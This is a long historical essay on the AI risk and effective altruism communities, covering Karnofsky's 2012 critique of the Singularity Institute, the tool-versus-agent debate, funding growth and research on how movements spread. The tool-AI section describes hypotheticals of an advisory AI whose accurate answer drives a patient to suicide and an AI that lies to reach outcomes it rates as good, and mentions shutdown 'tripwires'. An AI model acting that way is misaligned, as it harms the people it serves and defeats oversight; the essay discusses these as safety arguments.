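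Beckstead replied that a donor needs only a minimum, not an exact number, and thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Counting only people alive at the time, that would save about seven lives on average. A generous donor could probably save more than that through a good health charity, so Beckstead's figure makes the donation reasonable but not obviously the best choice, unless future generations count too. Karnofsky was unwilling to set even a minimum for the institute's chance of success.

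When Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, they pointed to Jaan Tallinn, who had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal without finding one. Karnofsky wanted more tangible evidence of ability. If the staff had rare insights into AI, he said, they should be able to turn some into harmless products such as translation software. The staff worried that this could speed up the development of dangerous AI. They also had no immediate plans for using more money, so GiveWell had little reason to send them donors.

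### The 2012 criticism

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He posted it in May 2012 on LessWrong, where he expected everyone interested to see it. Muehlhauser, Beckstead and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, had read a draft.

Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a very powerful AI and a formal argument that its goals were safe, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched the AI on. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them, and that this plan would risk the world on an untested theory. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure.

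Karnofsky thought the institute had ignored a safer option. Google Maps compares possible routes and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. He called software like this a tool, and software that carries out the best action itself an agent. If programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step. A very capable tool could then help people work out how to build a safe agent, and might make the institute's earlier theory obsolete.

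Karnofsky also doubted that anyone could do useful work so far in advance. In a 2011 exchange that GiveWell recorded, Tallinn suggested researching "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it misbehaved. Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought better tools might transform the world before AGI arrived, and that safety might prove to be part of making an AI work. For example, he believed that the programmers of IBM's quiz-playing system Watson judged its intelligence by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would.

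The rest of the post was about the organisation, and *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a separate LessWrong thread, reprints that part for discussion. Karnofsky found few impressive achievements or endorsements, and he got the impression from the Summits that Thiel and Kurzweil, the best-known supporters, disagreed with the institute about safety. The 2009 theft bothered him, and so did how little the institute had said about it. He also thought its staff believed, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. He had enjoyed the Sequences, but said they didn't prove their author's rationality, just as good essays about basketball wouldn't prove that the writer could play. People who believe they are unusually rational may blame their critics' reasoning when an argument fails to convince, and so never improve the argument.

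### The dispute over tools

Yudkowsky answered only the point about tools. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012), he argued that a machine that only gives advice is much harder to build safely than it sounds. A driver can understand a route that Google Maps proposes, but if a machine proposes a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people may have to trust it because they have no way to check the claim.

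Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong reader. A patient asks a machine how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The machine replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide. The prediction was accurate, and it ended the disease at no cost. Telling the machine to aim for a good outcome instead of an accurate answer might lead it to lie whenever lying would produce an outcome it rates as good. Yudkowsky concluded that tools and agents need much the same safety research, so the institute would want nearly the same team either way.

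He also denied that tools were an obvious idea the institute had negligently overlooked. Well-known AI researchers had proposed many different solutions, and he listed a dozen or so people who had not settled on this one. Plenty of ordinary software acts without human approval, such as systems that adjust a car's fuel mix or trade shares in microseconds. As for the 90% chance of disaster, he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 careful experts would all miss something.

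Karnofsky then tried to make his proposal more precise using AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. A program would calculate AIXI's plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about it. People would adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and only then carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can only pursue goals about its own sensory input, and that nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world. He also doubted that a machine could explain a superhuman plan without working out how its listeners would react to different explanations.

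A system administrator commented on Karnofsky's post that when he writes a program that answers a question reliably, he soon lets it act on the answers, because he doesn't want to keep being interrupted. This turned out to be a good forecast. In 2023, a commenter on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* could still describe the leading systems as "extremely non-agentic", but companies have since given them the ability to carry out long tasks on their own. Karnofsky seems to have been more accurate about the value of experiment, since developers have built today's systems by repeatedly training and testing them, without first completing a theory of safe goals.

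### What the institute conceded

Muehlhauser agreed with much of the criticism of the institute. He accepted that its arguments were often vague, that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and that its leaders had overestimated their own rationality. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he said that when he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Many of the improvements he was making came directly from a beginner's guide to running non-profits.

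Yudkowsky wrote that he had never had the ability to run the institute and had known it. The people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either, and it had survived until Muehlhauser's arrival because donors kept giving. One reader reasonably asked whether an institute that had missed the basics of management might also be missing the basics when it disagreed with AI researchers. Another, who had watched several young charities make the same mistakes, thought the institute was fairly normal.

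Muehlhauser defended the years of movement-building as groundwork for a research team. He also argued that the case for safety research did not depend on a sudden intelligence explosion, since machines would eventually do most work anyway and might not do what people want. Karnofsky replied that a broader mission made it more important for donors to be confident in the organisation, because it is harder to check whether community-building is succeeding than whether a mathematician has solved a problem.

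Readers were mostly impressed with Karnofsky. One reader, who came to LessWrong more for its philosophy than for AI, had often heard there that donating to the institute was a good idea and now doubted it. Another thought the post merely summed up complaints that members had been making for years.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky later changed his mind, though apparently not because of the institute's replies. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not seem to have strong reasons for dismissing it. When he skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out, he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem.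 Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and saw no AI researchers using his argument about tools.

Reports from the Puerto Rico conference settled the matter for him. He had thought experts were keeping quiet because they had good objections, but he now believed nobody was an expert on the question, because it did not belong to any established field. Progress in machine learning had also weakened his argument, since it suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools and that people might not be able to see how either worked.

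This was a sensible test of his earlier belief, because a widely discussed book was likely to bring out a decisive objection if many researchers had one. But the lack of one is only modest evidence that the danger is real, especially if most researchers had hardly thought about it. His surroundings had also changed, and by 2016 he shared a house with Beckstead. He considered this a minor influence, though people are not very good at judging what influences them.

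In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) also wrote that he used to be very suspicious of simple arguments with startling conclusions, but now thought they deserved serious attention until someone found a flaw. He was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

### From scepticism to a billion dollars a year

Karnofsky made AI risk a major priority for Open Philanthropy in 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he called it a larger bet that year than any of the funder's other areas, though not necessarily in money. One early grant, to OpenAI, was for $30 million, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky*.

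The funder changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

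The funder now also moves quickly. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Muehlhauser, who once had to answer Karnofsky's complaints about the Singularity Institute, now helps choose grants at Coefficient Giving.

### Earning to give

Karnofsky's change of mind was part of a larger merger between people worried about AI and people trying to make charity more effective. The two groups had already arrived at a similar idea about careers. In June 2010, the Lifeboat Foundation (2010), a non-profit concerned with existential risk, announced the Existential Risk Reduction Career Network. Its members would look for well-paid jobs and give away a large part of their income, an approach effective altruists call "earning to give", and they would help one another get hired. The organisers hoped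 the network would eventually provide much of the funding for groups such as the Singularity Institute.

Muehlhauser gave the first interview in a series about high-impact jobs by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation in the effective altruism movement. In *High impact interview 1* (2012), he said that most skilled people who wanted to reduce existential risk should go into a field like finance or software and donate, because organisations working on it had so little money to hire people. He wanted to hire about nine mathematicians as good as the young John Conway to work with Yudkowsky. He thought the team might cost as little as $5 million a year, which is about what Coefficient Giving now commits every two days.

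He also told 80,000 Hours that funding was the institute's main limit, less than a year after its staff had told Karnofsky they had no immediate plans for more funding. The institute's plans had grown in the meantime, but Karnofsky said in January 2012 that nobody had yet spelled out for him how it would use the money. Donors to a malaria charity can count the nets, but Muehlhauser acknowledged that no unit exists for measuring reductions in existential risk. He often worried that his work was making the risk worse.

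### Student groups

Effective altruists also adopted the local meetup. Raymond Arnold, the New York organiser who later defended the concentration in Berkeley, announced THINK, The High Impact Network, on LessWrong in August 2012. *The High Impact Network (THINK)* (Arnold, 2012) reported that 20 meetups were preparing to start that autumn and organisers were discussing another 30. The weekly meetings described by Tulane University resembled those of LessWrong groups, usually with a discussion topic, a related activity and free time to talk.

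How much to say about existential risk was a difficult question. One person involved wrote that leaving it out would defeat much of the purpose, but that too many strange topics might drive people away. A member of a utilitarian forum had raised a related worry in *Strategic/Effective Altruism Network* (2012), that LessWrong's readers, who far outnumbered the other effective altruist groups, might dominate any joint network and put off newcomers who cared about something else.

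THINK never became as large as its launch suggested. According to the EA Forum's *THINK*, it had around 25 volunteers and was present on about a dozen American campuses before activity declined and another network took over its chapters.

One group that lasted was at Stanford. Alex Richard, a member, recounts that the university took more than two years to recognise it, partly because of its close link to THINK. No more than four people came to any meeting in the first year. The group later had 20 to 25 regulars and met twice a week. Only a fifth to a quarter of those who tried it became regulars, which implies that between 80 and 125 people tried it. About a quarter of the regulars came through notices on the EA Forum and LessWrong's list of meetups.

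### The summits

In summer 2013, about 60 people gathered in a house in the San Francisco Bay Area for a week-long Effective Altruism Summit. Leverage Research, a small research group whose head had attended a CFAR workshop, organised the event. The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Summit Day 1* describes introductions from eight organisations, including MIRI, CFAR, 80,000 Hours and an animal charity. Speakers included Karnofsky, Thiel, Tallinn and Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about poverty had inspired many effective altruists.

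The summit let people who had argued online hear one another out. When Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser the following January, Yudkowsky said he had learned most of what he knew about Karnofsky's views on existential risk at the summit. *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) records that Karnofsky preferred the broader category of global catastrophic risks, which includes disasters that humanity would survive. Karnofsky later said this conversation had helped convince him that MIRI's staff did not rely on tiny probabilities. They thought the scenarios they worried about had at least a few per cent chance of happening, and could give reasons.

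*Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014), LessWrong's announcement of the next gathering, described rationality and existential risk as part of effective altruism "more than ever". By 2015 the event had moved to Google's offices. HuffPost reported that more than 400 people attended and that Musk was among the speakers.

### The 2014 survey

Volunteers from two effective altruist groups surveyed the movement in 2014 and published the results the next year. Of the 2,408 people who took part, 1,146 gave usable responses, and 813 of those considered themselves effective altruists. The most common ways they had first heard of the movement were LessWrong, friends and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. MIRI was their fourth most popular charity, behind the three that GiveWell recommended.

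A critic with a background in medicine argued that the survey's results were close to useless for describing the movement, because LessWrong had advertised the survey on its main page while Giving What We Can had not emailed its members about it. The critic compared this to a survey of Oxford's Christians that only the Catholic priest promotes, which would find that most of them are Catholic. To use invented numbers, if LessWrong readers were 15% of effective altruists but three times as likely as the others to answer, they would make up about 35% of respondents.

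The organisers had warned about this bias and tried to measure it by contacting a random sample of the movement's Facebook group, but about four in five did not reply. The critic could not say how large the bias was either, and would not have been surprised by anything from a few per cent to a factor of three. Both sides accepted that the survey could still provide minimum numbers. It shows that many people had come to effective altruism through LessWrong, but not whether LessWrong readers dominated the movement, as some had feared in 2012.

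### Julia Wise's change of mind

Some effective altruists took years to accept the AI part of the merger. Julia Wise was already devoted to global health when she read a lot of LessWrong in the summer of 2011. She could see how AI might end the world, but did not want money to go to AI safety. She later thought she had reasons she did not admit to herself at the time: AI safety competed with a cause she loved, she could not see what donations to the Singularity Institute would achieve, and its supporters all seemed to be "California tech guys".

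In 2017 a friend and colleague of Wise's became very worried that powerful AI might arrive soon. The friend had once worked for an early version of MIRI, but she was also a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit and a member of Giving What We Can. Wise saw her as one of her own people and began to take the danger seriously. When Wise looked at the field again, she found newer projects, such as work on AI policy, that were easier to understand. Having children also made her care more about the future.

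Wise kept donating to global health and to building the effective altruism community. She did not become a major donor to AI safety because by then many others wanted to give, and she saw little obvious work that lacked funding. But she started encouraging other people to consider working on catastrophic risks. Looking back, she thought she could have taken her annoyance with "AI people" as a sign that she was judging the group instead of the argument.

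## The psychology of joining and spreading a movement

Julia Wise had known the argument about AI risk for about six years before a worried friend got her to take it seriously. Sociologists and psychologists who study how people come to join a cause have mostly looked at riots, civil rights work and health habits. None of this research was about AI. The early AI risk community did not keep the records needed to test it properly, so the community's history can illustrate the researchers' theories, and sometimes count against them, but cannot prove them.

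### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagines 100 people in a square who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. At that number, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

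If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, one person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a troublemaker surrounded by solid citizens. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what their group does.

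More generally, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have joined by time *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Small changes in the mix of thresholds can have huge effects. If 100 people have normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25, about six of them end up rioting when the standard deviation is just under 12.2, and nearly all of them when it is just over.

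Granovetter also let people in his model give more weight to their friends. Someone with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 stays out. But suppose this person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and counts each friend twice. They then see the equivalent of 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and join.

Real groups are probably less fragile than the crowd in the square. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups. If people sometimes join slightly before they reach their threshold, one missing person won't necessarily stop the rest from joining.

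The New York meetup can illustrate the model but can't test it, because nobody measured its members' thresholds. Jasen Murray promised to turn up even if nobody else did, which gave him a threshold of 0. Suppose ten other readers in the city had thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. They would all have stayed home without Murray's promise, each waiting for someone else to come. His promise would bring the reader with a threshold of 1, then the reader with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten came. But if the reader with a threshold of 1 moved away, Murray would be alone, because each of the other nine would need at least two people to be there first.

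Promising to come twice a month helps, because different people are free on different days. If each meetup has a 30% chance of attracting somebody who is happy to meet just one other person, the chance of Murray being alone six times in a row is only about 12%. People also liked him, so he may have attracted them more than a single stranger would.

A weakness of the model is that it can explain almost any outcome afterwards. One can always attribute a meetup's growth to suitable thresholds among its members, or its failure to a gap between thresholds. To test the model, researchers would have to ask people beforehand how many others they wanted to see at the meetup, and then check who came.

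### Friends and following through

In the summer of 1964, civil rights groups recruited volunteers, mostly white students from northern universities, to register Black voters in Mississippi and teach in temporary schools. The project, called Freedom Summer, was dangerous, and in June members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers. The sociologist Doug McAdam later used the project's application forms to compare 720 people who went to Mississippi with 241 who applied but did not go.

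The volunteers belonged to more organisations than the people who stayed at home, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and closer ties to other participants. *Activism and social linkages* reports that they "were not appreciably more committed", but that their ties put them in a better position to act on their commitment. It also reports that volunteers who were still active years later had kept more of their links to organisations and other activists.

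McAdam's comparison is unusually useful because it includes people who did not take part. But everyone in it had already applied, so it cannot show how people first become interested in a cause. Students with activist friends may also have differed from the others in ways the forms did not record, such as having parents who would let them go.

Several stories from the AI risk community fit McAdam's result. Muehlhauser applied to the Singularity Institute after a volunteer talked him into it on Skype. Garrabrant found his research partner at his local meetup, and the four Chicago members who moved to the Bay Area in 2015 all went within three months of each other. But most people seem to have discovered the community by reading, and few survey respondents had found LessWrong through a friend. Friends may have more influence on whether people make sacrifices for a cause than on whether they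 hear about it.

These stories are all about people who acted, and the community has no good equivalent of McAdam's 241. The closest may be the promising applicants to MIRI's 2013 workshops, fewer than half of whom attended that year. Many who attended had had little contact with MIRI before, so close ties to its staff were clearly not essential for a week of mathematics. Repeating McAdam's comparison would require finding out whether those who didn't attend had fewer friends in the community, and which of them had declined an invitation rather than never received one.

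### Reinforcement and clusters

People can learn that a meetup exists from a single acquaintance. Researchers call something that can spread through one contact a simple contagion. It travels fastest through long ties, which connect people who have no friends in common, because each tie carries it to a new group of people. A complex contagion is something people usually take up only after several of their contacts have.

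A close group is better than a scattered one at spreading a complex contagion, which people adopt only after contact with more than one adopter. Suppose Ann and Ben have joined a movement, each invites two friends, and everyone needs two invitations before joining. If they invite the same two friends, both friends join. If they invite different friends, four people get one invitation each and none of them joins.

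Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested this idea on 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each participant had an anonymous profile and was assigned six or eight "health buddies", whom they could not contact directly. Centola studied whether participants registered for a health forum that only they could use. Whenever someone registered, their buddies got an email inviting them to register too.

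Centola randomly assigned people to two kinds of network. In the clustered networks, many of a person's buddies were also buddies with one another, while in the random networks they usually were not. Everyone in a matched pair of networks had the same number of buddies, so the networks differed only in who was connected to whom. Centola ran six pairs for three weeks each, with 98 to 144 people per network, and started each network from a single random point.

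On average, 53.77% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38.26% in the random ones. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after a second email than after one, and a third email raised the chance a little further.

People who had received more emails before registering also used the forum more. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one email ever came back, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three. This comparison is less convincing, because Centola did not randomly assign the number of emails. Someone who registers after the first email may just be more likely to sign up for things on impulse.

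Centola expected people to need more reinforcement for something hard, such as dieting, than for something easy, such as registering for a free website. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) found the same pattern in simulations. Reinforcement from several people mattered most when a norm was burdensome to follow and people strongly preferred to conform. When the norm was easy to follow and people cared less about conforming, it spread quickly and clusters made little difference. Experimental support has also grown since 2010. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) describes a nationwide randomised experiment in which having several active contacts raised adoption by more than a model of independent influences predicted.

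The case for clusters has a serious theoretical problem, though. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, point out that people sometimes act after hearing from only one contact. They simulated 1,000 people arranged in a ring, each linked to the four nearest. People normally joined only after two of their contacts had. Replacing half the links with random ones, most of them long, made joining spread faster if people had more than about a 0.74% chance of joining in each round after a single contact had joined. Once enough neighbours have joined, two of them will happen to have links to the same distant person, who can then start a new cluster.

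Some of Centola's participants registered after one email, yet the clustered networks still did better, possibly because his networks were small. In the model of Eckles and colleagues, the advantage of long ties grows with network size, so 144 people may be too few for it to appear.

The community had both weak and strong ties. LessWrong connected strangers in different cities, while people in the meetups and Berkeley's group houses saw one another often. If the research is right, the forum would have been better at spreading the argument, and the houses better at getting people to change careers. The surviving evidence is consistent with this, but it comes mostly from people who stayed.

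Complex contagion, rather than inferential distance, could also explain why MIRI's 2013 talks did better with effective altruists than at universities and Facebook. An engineer who liked the talk at Facebook may never have heard colleagues mention the subject again, whereas effective altruists could discuss it with friends who had also attended.

If listeners lacked background, MIRI should have given them more to read, but if they lacked reinforcement, it should have tried to interest whole research groups at once. The Puerto Rico conference came close to doing this, since each researcher there could see several respected colleagues taking the risk seriously. But the conference also came with money, so its success does not show which explanation is right.

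### Advice for activists

Nick Cooney, who founded the animal protection group The Humane League, collected psychological research for activists in *Change of Heart* (2010). Some of his advice is about small first requests. In the classic experiment on these, in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their lawn. About 17% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76% when someone had earlier asked them to display a tiny sign on the same subject.

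Later experiments mostly found much weaker effects. Reviews that pooled dozens of them reported a small average benefit, and some studies found none. An activist can reasonably start with an easy request, but should not expect to quadruple the number of people who agree to a hard one.

Cooney also recommended appealing to social norms by telling people that others already do what the activist wants. In a well-known American study, hotel guests reused their towels more often when a card told them that most guests did so. A later German study did not find that this worked better than an ordinary environmental message. The effect looks more reliable for electricity use, which fell by about 2% in large randomised trials in the United States when households received letters comparing their consumption with their neighbours'. That reduction is useful across hundreds of thousands of homes, but using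 slightly less electricity is a much smaller change than giving up a career.

Norms can also work against a cause that is still small. Most LessWrong members gave nothing to the Singularity Institute or CFAR, so an honest message about members' giving would have shown readers that not giving was normal.

It is unclear how much LessWrong's members used Cooney's book. Yudkowsky had published his recruiting plan in 2009, before *Change of Heart* came out, so the book was not its source. The community's usual route from a novel to a forum, a meetup and then a workshop looks like a series of growing requests, but indirect outreach was supposed to work by teaching people something, rather than by getting them to say yes to something small first.

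LessWrong's readers may also have been a difficult audience for such methods, because people who read about persuasion for fun are more likely to notice when someone is using it on them. One reader had complained about "fake rapport" in the Singularity Institute's 2010 call for volunteers.

### Why people who prize dissent find it hard to cooperate

Yudkowsky tried to explain why the community was bad at organising in *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, the 2009 essay about his early fundraising appeal. He argued that people who value independent thought get used to speaking up when they disagree, but keep quiet when they approve because they feel that agreeing aloud would make them look like followers.

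Granovetter's model shows why this could do so much damage, since people can respond only to the participants they know about. If the person with a threshold of 0 gives money and tells no one, the person with a threshold of 1 keeps waiting, and so does everyone else, even though the whole crowd would have given if the first donation had been public.

Yudkowsky wanted members to keep disagreeing, but also to say so when they agreed. His theory rests largely on his own experience, though, and is convenient for someone whose appeal had met with objections. Some objectors may just have had good reasons not to give.

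Yudkowsky took up a related problem the same month in *Your Price for Joining* (2009). Many people will help a group only if it first changes something they dislike, and he thought his readers demanded far too much. He advised, roughly, that if a group is acting in good faith and a flaw is not worth the effort of fixing yourself, the flaw is not a good enough reason to withhold help from a cause you believe in.

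A project loses many potential members if people join only when they agree with all its decisions, because people object to different things. In an invented example, a project makes six controversial decisions, and 90% of sympathisers like each one, independently of the others. If people join only when they like all six, 53% of them join, compared with 89% if they will tolerate one decision they dislike.

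Demanding a lot before joining a group can also be useful, however. In 2012, Karnofsky wanted better evidence that the Singularity Institute was competent before he would support it, and his criticism led its director to admit several faults in public. If every sympathetic outsider had followed Yudkowsky's advice and joined in, the institute would have had less reason to admit its faults. Yudkowsky also stood to gain if readers demanded less, since his institute was the main group asking for their help.

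### When the moderates leave

A group can also have too little disagreement. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007) suggested that some groups seem to become more fanatical after a scandal or a failed prophecy because the doubters leave first. Suppose ten members put the chance that their group is right at 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, for an average of 55%. If the three most sceptical members leave, the average rises to 70%, although nobody has changed their mind. The remaining members then hear less criticism, so some may become more certain.

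The name comes from a method of cooling a gas, in which physicists let the fastest atoms escape from a trap so that the rest have less energy on average. One of Yudkowsky's examples was a transhumanist mailing list where a small group of social democrats kept insulting the libertarians. Most of the libertarians quit, most of the others stopped posting, and the list's politics moved well to the left. Another was the split among followers of the novelist Ayn Rand after they learned of her long affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden. Many of them left with Branden, and those who stayed were the ones who believed in Rand most.

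A commenter on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example*, a later LessWrong post, pointed out that Russell Hardin had already proposed the same mechanism in a book arguing that much apparently irrational behaviour is rational.

Yudkowsky advised groups to wait until well after it seems justified before expelling someone. Once the most extreme critic has gone, the next most critical member stands out, and the group may want to expel that person too. An articulate critic also makes milder disagreement look reasonable. But he accepted that a technical mailing list gets little done unless it excludes people who do not know the subject. A commenter on *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* pointed out that excluding dissenters helps a group make faster progress, but if it is the wrong group, that progress will be towards the wrong things. MIRI's invitation-only research forum later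 faced this trade-off.

### What happened to the flying saucer group

Part of Yudkowsky's evidence came from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers secretly joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. She predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that aliens would first rescue her followers in flying saucers. Neither the aliens nor the flood came. Early that morning, Martin received what became known as the Christmas message, which said that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

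According to the book, Martin's committed followers kept their faith and began looking for converts, which they had previously avoided. The book attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with what they have done or seen. Followers who had given up jobs and friends for the prophecy could not bear to have been wrong, and winning converts would reassure them. Yudkowsky explained such groups differently. He noted that one member had walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land, and argued that the sceptical members leave while the fanatics remain.

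Kelly (2025) argues in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* that there was little to explain, because the group broke up. Kelly used Festinger's recently unsealed archival papers and UFO magazines from the time. These sources show that Martin and her chief followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, tried hard to spread the message for months before the deadline. They had published the prophecy in a magazine, planned a book and lectured teenage visitors about who would be saved.

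The book also seems to treat similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a salesman who had come to sell cemetery plots. On 18 December, she spent an hour and a half doing the same with an air force sergeant. The book uses the sergeant's visit to illustrate the group's efforts to win converts, but treats the salesman's as part of a period when the group made hardly any.

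The researchers strongly influenced the events they were studying. Martin believed that Riecken, whom she called Brother Henry, had special spiritual importance, and he played along. On the night the aliens failed to arrive, he mocked her first attempt at an explanation and left the house. Charles Laughead followed him out. Riecken said he was struggling with doubt and asked for help, and Laughead told him passionately that he had given up nearly everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin cheered up and wrote the Christmas message.

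Martin soon told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. Followers she gained later in life compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy or the Christmas message. A writer for Discover who read the book found little evidence that most of the group believed for more than a few days.

Kelly may go too far in places. He says Martin recanted, but she and the Laugheads kept believing in messages from aliens for years. The group was also under unusual pressure, since the police were interested in Martin and the Laugheads were fighting to keep their children. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas says Kelly focused too much on the search for converts and too little on how the leaders' belief in UFOs deepened. A commenter on LessWrong's *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* accepted that the researchers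 had interfered more than they admitted, but saw little evidence that they knew their main claims were false.

Cognitive dissonance theory never depended on this one group, but its laboratory evidence has problems too. In one standard experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion, and those who feel they chose to do so are supposed to move further towards the essay's position than those who were told to. *When Replication Fails* discusses the largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat this experiment, which did not find the expected effect. The participants may not have felt enough of a difference between choosing and being told, so the failure does not refute the theory.

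The LessWrong post that announced Kelly's paper suggested that the paper should also affect how readers see Yudkowsky's essay, and it does weaken half of the essay's argument. Some people did leave early, as the argument requires. The book describes one new follower who went out for a drink with her boyfriend after an early disappointment and never came back, and at least four others left or broke the group's curfew before the final deadline. But the argument also requires a core that stayed together and grew more fanatical, and Martin's group does not seem to have had one for long.

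His other religious examples are weak for a different reason. He named the Jehovah's Witnesses and the Unarians, who had expected a fleet of spaceships. Both groups survived failed predictions for 1975, but groups that collapse after a failed prophecy are much harder to notice. Kelly also cites research on the Jehovah's Witnesses in the Netherlands, which found that the failed prediction harmed their efforts to win converts.

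The AI risk community offers little support for the theory of evaporative cooling either. The Roko's basilisk affair might have driven moderates away, but LessWrong's readership grew quickly afterwards, and the share of survey respondents who named AI as the most likely catastrophe fell between 2011 and 2012. This is not strong evidence against the theory, because new arrivals could have hidden the fact that core members were becoming more extreme. In the local groups, the people who left were often the most committed. They moved to Berkeley to work on the cause, and in places like Vancouver the members who stayed behind lost some of their enthusiasm.

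## Insularity and harm in close communities

The committed members who moved to Berkeley often worked, lived and spent their evenings with the same few people. This made it easy to start projects together, but critics began to ask whether such a group could still notice its own mistakes. Later reports showed that some people in close groups had suffered serious harm.

### The First Monday study

In an April 2024 article in the online journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues made the fullest academic case that the field was closed. They argued that effective altruists, people worried about existential risk and several overlapping groups had merged into an "AI safety epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge.

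The researchers examined four of the community's activities: forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argued that recruiting people and producing knowledge had become one system, in which each strengthened the other. They imagined a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a student group, takes a job building language models, and spends spare time reading safety papers on the forums. The student realises that a single community has shaped most of these choices. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where the researchers were colleagues, they were also studying how people in alignment do their daily work.

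The prizes show how hard it is to judge openness. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could greatly change its views about AI. The offer was unusually generous to critics, but the fund chose the questions and the terms in which people had to answer them. The fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's company that November.

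The study's main weakness is that it describes one community in depth without comparing it with others. Economists also have conferences, prizes and mentors who tell students what to work on. To show that AI safety is unusually closed, researchers would need to measure something like how often its papers cite outsiders, and do the same for other young fields. Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, which deals more with present-day harms such as discrimination, do mostly work with people in their own field, but that does not show which field closed itself off.

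The editors of the special issue that included the study were also suspicious of mainstream computer science. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes their view that the field's publications seem limited by the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists". If they are right, moving AI safety into computer science departments would not have guaranteed independent criticism.

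### Did working outside universities cost the field scrutiny?

By 2025 a young researcher could train, find funding and publish in AI safety entirely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that this solved some of academia's problems and created others.

Speed was the main attraction. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay he compared to three years in other fields. People who expect AGI within two years do not want to spend much of that time waiting for reviewers. The reviews are also often poor, because reviewers are unpaid and some overworked academics have handed the work to ChatGPT.

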